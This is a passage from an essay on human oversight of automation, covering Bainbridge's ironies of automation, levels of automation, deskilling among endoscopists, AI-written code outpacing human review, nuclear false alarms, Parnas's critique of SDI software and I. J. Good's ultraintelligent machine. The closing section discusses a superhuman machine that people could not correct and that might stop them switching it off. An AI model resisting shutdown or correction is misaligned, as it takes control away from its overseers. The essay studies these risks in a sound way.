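Bainbridge argued that engineers automate a plant partly because they regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient. But designers make mistakes too, and these can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. The operator also still has to do whatever tasks the engineers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job. He mostly watches the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, takes over or calls someone more experienced. Engineers call this supervisory control. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing number of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

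Even a highly motivated person cannot watch something closely for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm therefore has to detect problems instead, and someone must notice when the alarm breaks down. Some plants make operators keep a log of readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The operator also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the company installed it to decide faster than he can, weigh more factors and apply its criteria more accurately. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, he has little basis even for that, and Bainbridge called his task "impossible".

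An operator who only watches a plant loses his skill at controlling it. When an experienced operator moves a plant to a new level of output, he makes few adjustments and the output rises or falls smoothly. When a beginner does it, the output swings back and forth around the target. The skill of knowing how much to adjust, and when, suffers most without practice, so an operator who has watched for years may control the plant like a beginner. If he takes over and the readings start to swing, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his adjustment.

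The operator's knowledge fades as well. People remember best what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results, so a classroom course is a poor substitute. He also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out. An operator who has only been watching lacks this knowledge when the alarm sounds, and he may have to act at once.

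The operator takes over only when something is wrong and the usual actions may not work. He is therefore less skilled and busier just when he needs more skill than usual and fewer distractions. Bainbridge reported a concern that this problem was hidden in the plants of her time because the people watching them had once run them by hand. Later operators would not have that experience.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, argued in 1980 that computer control could alienate the people who work with it. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, though boredom would also explain it. Operators who only monitored a process had a dull job with heavy responsibility and no chance to acquire the abilities it required. Some insisted on high pay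 as the last sign of their former status. But automation did not always cause dissatisfaction. In a preliminary study that Bainbridge cites, operators felt a greater sense of achievement when their process was easy to control, whether by hand or with adequate automatic controls.

The argument applies wherever a machine normally does the work, a person has to handle the cases it gets wrong, and the necessary skill fades without use. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, looked for the same ironies in case studies from three fields that depend on critical technology. More recently, a software practitioner's blog post, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applied them to office workers who monitor AI agents. These workers are worse off than plant operators in one respect, because a plant's computer can compare a temperature with its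 target value and sound an alarm, but no such target exists for a paragraph of legal advice. However, they can often postpone reviewing a document, while plant operators have to respond to a failing power station immediately.

### Where the power to refuse disappears

Sheridan had already helped to create a scale for describing how much control a person retains. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, distinguished ten levels of automation. They did not think engineers could yet build a fully autonomous undersea robot, and they favoured modest computer help for a person who kept the planning and the decisions. Their original table ran to three pages, and later writers usually shorten it. The version in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of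 human interaction with automation*, runs roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
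8. The computer acts and informs the person only if he asks.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

Suppose a chemical reactor is overheating. Dumping its contents would waste a day's production but might prevent an explosion, and the control computer calculates that this is the best action. At level 4 the computer recommends dumping the contents, but the operator has to open the valve himself. At level 5 he only has to press a button to approve, and if he is out of the room, the contents are not dumped. At level 6 he has thirty seconds to stop the computer, and if he is out of the room, it dumps the contents. At level 7 the computer dumps the contents and notifies him afterward.

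The operator formally loses the power to refuse between levels 6 and 7, but he loses much of it between levels 5 and 6, where his silence starts to count as consent. Thirty seconds is also far too short to form a picture of the process, which took Bainbridge's operators up to half an hour. He can press the veto button, but he doesn't know enough to judge when he should. A company might point to the button as proof of human oversight, though in practice the system would work much as it does at level 7. Even at level 5, an operator who approves every recommendation is not using his power to refuse. The scale describes what the operator is allowed to do and leaves out Bainbridge's concern, which was whether he is still able to do it.

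A high level of automation is sometimes safer. Bainbridge wanted systems to shut themselves down where a shutdown is simple and cheap. Some failures, such as those in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, develop within seconds, and for these she required a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. She wrote that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

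### Bainbridge's remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy for lost skill is practice, and Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift. She expected some managers to find this laughable, and said they must then pay for simulators. A crude simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has anticipated, so she wanted operators to learn general strategies for extreme situations rather than specific responses. She also thought written procedures inadequate, because they cannot cover every possibility. Companies trained operators to follow instructions, but still relied on them to work out what to do when the instructions fell short.

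She recommended alarms to help operators notice trouble, and if necessary alarms that monitor other alarms. But she warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people, as had happened at Three Mile Island. Displays could show the correct value beside the actual one, though operators will not keep looking at a screen if the computer almost never fails. Operators who have learned to depend on computer displays may be lost if the displays go out in an emergency, so she endorsed a proposal to wire the most important instruments directly to the plant.

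An operator with a very clear display may also learn little about how the plant works, even if he reacts quickly, and he needs that knowledge when something unusual happens. Research on memory suggested that people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning, and a clear display can be taken in without effort. Bainbridge offered this as speculation, but it complicates the case for transparency made by Michie and Johnston, who wanted programs to present their reasons in terms that people could easily follow. Supervisors who read such explanations may not get enough practice in using their own judgement.

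On another point she anticipated them, putting clarity before efficiency where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail. She wanted the computer to work at a pace the person could follow. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A controller that compensates for a slow leak, for example, holds the readings steady and hides the fault until it can no longer compensate. The operator then faces a serious failure without having had any warning.

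The remaining remedy was to divide the work so that the person stayed involved. The experiments that Bainbridge reviewed gave no simple rule for how to divide it. In one, people controlled a single variable better by hand, but in a complex cockpit simulator an autopilot improved the results. In another, performance became worse with a computer's help, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. The operator must also know at every moment which tasks the computer is doing, or the two will have the same trouble as a human team whose members are unsure who is responsible for what. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined intermediate levels of automation, where the person and the computer share a task that designers had usually given entirely to one or the other.

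Training remains expensive under all these schemes. Operators get plenty of experience on the job if alarms go off several times a day, but Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. A company that automates to save on labour has little incentive to pay for that training.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

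Researchers can test part of her argument in medicine, because doctors sometimes work with an AI tool and sometimes without it. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI tool marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors measure the quality of the search by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

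In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was switched on. The researchers compared only unassisted examinations, from roughly three months before the AI was introduced and three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after its introduction to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

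Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower than before. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063.

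Something other than the AI may have caused the fall. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. The detection rate fell furthest at the two centres where it had been highest, which can happen when an unusually good period ends. Doctors also find less when they hurry, with or without AI, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, points out that nobody reported how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera.

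The examinations that used AI are another reason for caution. Their detection rate was 25.3 per cent, higher than that of the unassisted examinations in the same months but lower than the 28.4 per cent the doctors had achieved before they had the tool. Across 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, AI raised the rate from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent. If it also helped the Polish doctors, either they must have become worse at their part of the work even while using it, or the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find. The study cannot rule out the second explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because contact with it had made the doctors in the comparison groups worse.

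If the fall was real, reduced attention seems a more likely cause than forgetting. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and still did nearly half their examinations without AI. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected over-reliance on AI. A doctor used to seeing a marker on the screen may search less carefully when there isn't one. This resembles Bainbridge's problem of attention more than her problem of lost skill.

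In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested how endoscopists perform after losing access to AI. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three successive phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

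| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, but after it was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from where it had started. Most of the inexperienced group's apparent gain disappears when the analysis allows for differences between individual doctors. The three with the lowest starting rates did only 56 examinations together in the last phase. These doctors had also gained about 17 more months of experience by then, which could hide a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty includes a fall to about 23 per cent.

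Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. That recovery would help a hospital that gives up the tool, but Bainbridge's operators have to take over at the moment the automation fails. The Polish doctors were closer to that position because they were still using AI on other days. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. In a three-year study summarised in the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors with high detection rates continued to improve at unassisted examinations, and those with low rates did not change significantly. Doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, so this study does not settle whether AI erodes skill. The evidence that it does so in endoscopists remains thin and comes from doctors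 who learned to work without AI.

### Reviewing code that AI has written

Programmers have handed over much more of their work. A developer who wants to change a company's software submits a "pull request", which a colleague normally reads and approves before the change is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

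The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. By then, it had labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share checked by another AI program rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

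These percentages understate how much code now goes without human review. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in an equal length of time in April 2026. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. Reviewers were not doing less than before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading. Late in the study, the company also began approving some pull requests automatically, which moved them from about level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale to level 7 or higher.

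He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. When people did review AI-written code, they commented on it slightly more than on other code, and it took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to completion. This counts against the idea that reviewers had stopped paying attention.

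But these measures don't capture security holes, service failures or code that will be hard to maintain. Developers reverse a bad change only after someone notices the problem, and fewer people were checking. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, and its developers chose when to start using them. Even so, the figures are good evidence that human review can fall behind when AI speeds up coding, and that a company can meet its productivity target without this showing up in the target.

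The study did not measure whether the developers could still write or repair the software without help, so it does not test Bainbridge's claim about lost skill. But her question of who notices when the alarm has stopped working arises again, because automatic reviewers now check more of the code than people do. Many of the human reviewers learned to program before these tools existed, and a developer who joined the company in 2026 would have far fewer chances to learn that way.

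## Nuclear warning systems and decisions made in minutes

In 1980, the officers who watched for a Soviet missile attack had only minutes to decide whether to believe their computers, which collected sensor readings, combined them and displayed the result. An intercontinental missile took about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine took much less. Wiener had warned about this lack of time. The danger was greatest under launch on warning, a policy of firing nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed.

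### From the sensor to the president

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe how a warning would have developed. Satellites would detect the heat of the rocket motors shortly after launch. Coastal radars would then pick up any missiles fired from submarines, and several minutes later other radars would pick up the intercontinental ones. Heat and radar echoes are different physical signals, so a natural event that imitated one was unlikely to imitate the other.

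The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, gives warning times of 25 to 30 minutes from satellites and about 15 minutes from the long-range radars. An officer who waited for the radars to confirm a satellite report therefore lost 10 to 15 minutes of a missile's half-hour flight.

In the time that remained, duty officers at four command posts had to hold a "missile display conference". One post belonged to NORAD, the US-Canadian command that ran the warning system from inside a mountain in Colorado. If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, a "threat assessment conference" with senior officers followed, and then a "missile attack conference" with the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, understood that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

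A missile launched from a submarine could leave less time than that for the whole procedure. On 3 October 1979 a coastal radar mistook a falling rocket body for such a missile. Brzezinski's military assistant, Colonel William Odom, received the call at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he told Brzezinski that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

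False indications were common. Hart and Goldwater count 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Most arose because a sensor had picked up something harmless or operators had changed its settings. Over the same eighteen months, officers held another 147 conferences, nearly two a week, about detections that might have threatened North America. They held only four threat assessment conferences. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, lists five in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) because it includes one on 6 June 1980 that the senators do not. No alarm ever led to a missile attack conference.

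These counts provide little information about faults in the computers themselves. NORAD officials thought a computer or communications device sent false data two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of these incidents before June 1980.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says that missile crews went on the highest alert and that leaders decided against retaliation six minutes later, when satellite data did not confirm the attack.

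The missiles were part of a simulated attack that NORAD had been using to test its new computers. Press reports said that someone had loaded the wrong tape. But NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force's chief of staff that investigators had been unable to reproduce the exact failure after four months, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had been testing software on the same computers it used to detect real missiles, a practice that blaming the person who loaded the tape would not have changed. It then spent $16 million on a separate test centre.

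The failures of the following summer had a different cause. On 28 May 1980 a screen at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, a screen at a reserve command post showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, though NORAD began an investigation. The next incident began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown described it to Carter in a Department of Defense memorandum, *False Missile Alert* (1980).

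| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders its crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 submarine missiles |
| Soon after | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference; 220 intercontinental missiles appear, all marked as having already landed |
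| 32 | A threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Air Force staff told the senators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were being shown different attacks. Officers could check the alarm against its evidence, as Michie and Johnston later demanded, because the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's totals. NORAD's own screen never showed the false missiles, but NORAD could not see what its computers were sending to everyone else.

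The Pentagon traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in a device that prepared messages for the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent these posts messages to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same form as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the faulty chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD added a program to catch the error, but it failed to do so on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The chip does not fully explain the false warnings, because random 2s cannot produce the 9,000 missiles of 28 May or the 6 that the Pentagon's screen showed on 6 June. Brown later told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again in tests.

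The best-known false alarm involving Brzezinski may also have happened on the night of 3 June. Robert Gates, a former member of the national security staff, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. One minute before Brzezinski intended to phone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates blamed exercise tapes, and the Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. The hour and the numbers fit June better, since the screens showed 2,020 intercontinental and 200 submarine missiles that night.

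Hart and Goldwater concluded that the human part of the system had worked. Americans depended on computers for warning, they wrote, but "we are not controlled by them". This was true of any decision to fire, but less true of the order to start the bombers' engines. That step was not automated, but SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force upon any indication of an attack, which left him nothing to judge. After June, SAC told him to first compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors under most conditions.

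The senators defended the engine order as prudent because bombers on the ground had very few minutes to escape. Crews could also switch the engines off again, whereas nobody can recall a launched missile. But the conferences on 3 June ended 32 minutes after the first display, and an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Much of that time went on making sure everyone knew the alarm was false, so a real attack would not have followed the same schedule. Even so, officers who had recognised the error within minutes took almost a missile's full flight time to shut down the response.

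Brown was reassured by what he called "human safeguards", but he warned Carter that other faults would cause more false alarms. The political scientist Scott Sagan later argued that this confidence depended on favourable circumstances, and that officers might have launched the bombers or done worse if Soviet missile tests or a political crisis had coincided with the false displays. Reporters asked the Pentagon what would happen if Soviet officers saw American forces going on alert and put their own forces on alert in response. An unnamed official said only that he hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

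More scepticism was not a complete remedy either. Brown feared that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a real one, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers busy tracing stray data could have dealt with a real attack that followed. They proposed separating the people who judge whether an attack is under way from those who respond to it. GAO (1985) testified in September that false events were still occurring.

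### Petrov's five missiles

The best-known Soviet alarm came when Moscow already feared a nuclear attack. Documents released by the National Security Archive (2018) show that from 1981 the KGB's "main objective" was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a bunker south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

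Petrov later said he had not been certain. He thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radars showed nothing. The likely cause of the alarm was sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellite's sensors registered as the glow of rocket motors.

Petrov had less evidence that his alarm was false than the Americans had in June 1980. They knew within minutes that their sensors had detected nothing, while his alarm came from the sensors themselves, and the radars could not have detected real missiles until they rose above the horizon. His best argument was that an enemy would not begin a war with so few missiles. That was reasonable, but it would have misled him if the Americans had begun with a handful aimed at Soviet leaders and command posts. The case shows the value of an officer who knows enough to disbelieve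 his instruments, but another officer on duty that night might not have done the same.

### Firing before the first warhead lands

The main argument for launch on warning is that land-based missiles stand in fixed silos, where an accurate attack could destroy many of them before they left the ground. A president who waits for proof of an attack may have far less to retaliate with, and an enemy who knows he will not wait has less to gain by attacking. Opponents answered that submarines at sea would survive a first strike, so the United States could retaliate without launching missiles on the basis of a computer's warning. This was a strong argument about deterrence, though orders still had to reach the submarines after an attack on the command posts.

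By the late 1970s American war plans included an option that officials called "launch under attack". Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, believed this weakened an older safeguard, confirming that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. Virginia Schaefer, a peace campaigner, criticised the policy in *'Launch On Warning'*, an article in the magazine Science for the People. She wrote that people had learned to put up with computer errors in their bills and bank statements, but she compared an error in the warning system to the failure of a heart pacemaker, multiplied by millions.

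In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed a partly automatic alternative called Perimeter, for use if an American strike killed the country's leaders or cut them off. If the system detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to missiles in their silos. Blair was uneasy that it gave such power to so few people "with so much automation". One advantage over launch on warning was that leaders who trusted Perimeter to retaliate after their deaths had less reason to fire on an unconfirmed alarm.

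Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, asked in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) how far society should depend on computer decisions when a failure could be catastrophic. He did the work with Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group that began in 1981 among researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto centre. He reviewed the false alerts alongside failures of other large systems, and considered faulty hardware, mistaken specifications, programming errors and operator mistakes. He concluded that nobody could have enough confidence in such systems to justify launch on warning. Better components would prevent some failures, but the most serious ones tend to come from situations that nobody has thought to test.

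In 1984 Clifford Johnson, who worked with computers at Stanford University, sued Caspar Weinberger, the US secretary of defense, over launch on warning. He argued that the policy left so little time that computers and their operators would in effect decide whether to go to war. Johnson claimed that this unlawfully delegated two constitutional powers, Congress's power to declare war and the president's power as commander-in-chief.

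A federal court dismissed the case without deciding whether launch on warning was lawful, because it considered this a "political question" that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. Johnson had identified a real problem, but his legal claim had another weakness because the Constitution specifies who makes the decision but sets no minimum time for making it. A president who gives an order after three minutes has still made the decision in law, even if he has done little more than accept what his advisers saw on a screen.

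### Software that must work the first time

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), announced in March 1983, raised the same problem in a more extreme form. It was meant to shoot down Soviet missiles, ideally starting in the first few minutes of their flight, leaving people little chance to intervene. The US Strategic Computing programme also expected missile defence to rely almost entirely on automated systems.

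CPSR objected in "Strategic Computing: An Assessment", by Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, which also appeared in the journal Cybernetic (1985). The three argued that AI programs, like all other programs, may act inappropriately in situations their designers did not foresee. War produces many such situations, so they opposed giving AI any decision with potentially devastating consequences. They complained that the programme encouraged people to think AI would cope with the uncertainty that had defeated ordinary software.

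The most influential criticism came from David Parnas, who had helped develop software for Navy aircraft and was still a Navy consultant when he left a Pentagon panel on computing for SDI (The New York Times, 1985). He resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays with his letter. Parnas (1985) wrote in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that he did not object to weapons development in general.

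He began with a basic difference between software and most other engineering. A bridge that carries slightly more weight bends slightly more, so engineers can calculate its behaviour between the loads they have tested. Software has no such continuity, and a small change in its input can send it down an entirely different path. Nor can anyone test every path. A program with only 300 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible combinations. Programmers therefore test what they can, release the program and correct it as users find errors. Parnas argued that missile defence ruled out this method for several reasons:

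- The designers could not know the requirements. The program had to tell warheads from decoys, but an enemy could change the characteristics of both on the day of the battle.
- Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before it had to work, because a realistic test would require a full-scale nuclear attack.
- Nobody could repair it in use. Programmers had flown by helicopter to Navy ships to correct software, but this battle would be over before they had found the first error.

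The system would also have to meet absolute deadlines under an unpredictable workload, and an attacker might destroy any part of its network. Parnas concluded that people would "never be able to believe, with any confidence" that they had succeeded. The software might work during an attack, but nobody could know this in advance, so a government could not rely on it and would have to keep its nuclear weapons.

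Parnas did not expect AI to help with missile defence. Programmers built expert systems by trial and error, adding a rule whenever they found a case the old rules did not handle, and he trusted the result even less than a badly organised conventional program. Supporters always cited the same success, DEC's program R1, but he had read that it had become a "maintenance nightmare". Expert systems also depend on human expertise, and Parnas doubted that anyone alive could reliably distinguish warheads from decoys in flight, so there might be no knowledge to put into the rules.

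Some computer scientists hoped to replace testing with proof. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, provided someone has first written an exact specification of what the program should do. The proofs Parnas had seen dealt with programs of well under 500 lines, while GAO put NORAD's existing warning system at more than 10 million instructions. Even a proof for a program that large would not answer his other objection, that the specification itself might be wrong.

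Smith developed this point in a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war held in Budapest that same week. In "The Limits of Correctness", Smith (1985) acknowledged that researchers had begun to prove the correctness of more complex programs, including small operating systems. But he distinguished two relationships that the word "correct" tends to blur, one between a program and a model, and the other between that model and the world. A model is a simplified description of the world in which only certain objects and events exist. A proof can establish that a program meets its specification, given the model, but not that the model includes everything that matters, because the world is not a mathematical object and no one can prove theorems about it.

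His example was the alarm of October 1960, when a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon and reported a missile attack. The software could have followed its specification exactly and still raised the alarm, because its designers had not allowed for the moon. Similarly, the designers of the system Petrov was monitoring had not allowed for sunlight reflecting off clouds. In both cases, people prevented disaster by using knowledge that was missing from the model, and a fully automatic defence would have had no one to do this. In 1960, officers knew that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York, which made an attack on the United States unlikely.

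### The case for building it

John McCarthy, who had told the Serbelloni meeting in 1972 that it was too early to speculate, thought that Parnas and his allies were using their professional authority for political ends. His draft *Statement on SDI*, dated August 1985, survives in SAILDART, an archive of computer files from Stanford's AI laboratory. In it he wrote that no principle of computer science set an "inherent" limit on reliability or on the number of correct lines of code people could write. He cited AT&T's telephone switching software, which by his account contained nearly 50 million lines and worked. He added that nobody had fully explored the possibilities of mathematical methods and simulation.

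McCarthy was right that no theorem forbids such a program, but Parnas had not claimed that one did. The telephone example does not answer Parnas, because AT&T could try its software on real calls every day and correct it. A simulated attack can replace some of that experience, but the people who write it have to guess how the enemy will behave, which is the same gap in knowledge that Parnas had identified.

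By December McCarthy had a more practical argument, suggesting in a later SAILDART draft that software had caused far fewer failures in the space programme than hardware had, so there was room to spend more on software if SDI required it. He admitted that he got this impression from newspapers and proposed a survey of how often programming errors had caused failures, delays and extra costs in earlier systems. The survey would have been useful, but it would still have described systems that engineers could test and repair.

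The panel that Parnas had left, known as the Eastport Study Group, reported at the end of 1985 and made a stronger case. It accepted that a tightly centralised defence might be impossible to program, but blamed this on the designers, who had planned the weapons and sensors first and fitted the software in afterwards. The panel proposed groups of weapons and sensors that would operate largely on their own and exchange only limited information. It judged the software for this design feasible because engineers could test one group at a time, and if one group failed, the others could keep working.

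The benefit of decentralisation depends on why the parts fail. Suppose that ten stations each have a one-in-ten chance of failing. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is (1/10)¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they run the same program and the attack triggers an error in it, they all fail together, and the chance of losing all ten may still be one in ten. Parnas had already named independence in his essays as one of the conditions under which software could survive partial failures, and he thought that missile defence would not meet it.

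In January 1990 an AT&T switch in New York recovered from a fault and sent messages that exposed a software error in neighbouring switches. Those switches reset themselves and triggered the same error in others, and much of the company's long-distance service was out for about nine hours. Although the network was decentralised, the failure could spread because the switches ran the same program. Engineers were able to fix it because they had hours to work on it, time that Parnas had said the operators of a missile defence would not have.

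### What governments have promised since 2022

Several governments now officially support the rule that people must decide on nuclear use. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of adding AI to nuclear command systems, which called for such systems to remain under human control.

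None of these statements binds a state under international law. The pledges of 2022 and 2024 are declarations of policy that a later government can abandon, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. In the United States, Congress made it national policy, in a defence act signed in December 2024, that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. This provision is law, but it sets no penalty for breaking the policy and no test for deciding whether it has been broken.

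The commitments also differ in wording. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. A government could honour it and still let a program identify the attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, leaving the president three minutes to agree. The 2022 pledge goes further because it includes "informing" the decision, but it does not define which actions are critical or what the person involved must be able to check. In June 1980, the order to SAC's bomber crews was under human control, but the duty officer had instructions to give it whenever the screen showed missiles.

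The officers on duty that June could compare the sensor readings with the computer's totals and see that they disagreed. An AI system that merged the readings into a single assessment might prevent that comparison unless its designers kept the original data on a separate display. None of the three international statements requires such a display, sets a minimum time for the decision, or prohibits launch on warning.

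The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* proposes a stricter rule for equipment. It would keep any technology that engineers cannot assure is safe, including AI, out of nuclear command, and would use simpler hardware instead of software wherever possible. A government that followed this rule would lose any speed or accuracy that AI might add to its warnings. But its own engineers could check compliance before a crisis, which they cannot do with a promise that a president will use his judgement.

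## Machines more intelligent than people

The officers who dismissed the false alarms of 1980 had knowledge of the world that their computers lacked. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Donald Michie at Bletchley Park, asked what people could do about a machine that surpassed them at everything, including the judgement they would need to overrule it. They might be unable to understand or correct it, and it might keep them from switching it off. In 1970 Good wrote that he hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, and he proposed an association for the purpose, but few academics had taken any notice by that year. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, includes Good's 1970 passage.

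### Good's argument, step by step

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He devoted much of the paper to a theory of how the brain works, because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits. His argument about control takes up only a few sentences:

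1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. People will build one. Good thought this more probable than not before the end of the twentieth century.
3. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
4. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
5. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
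6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

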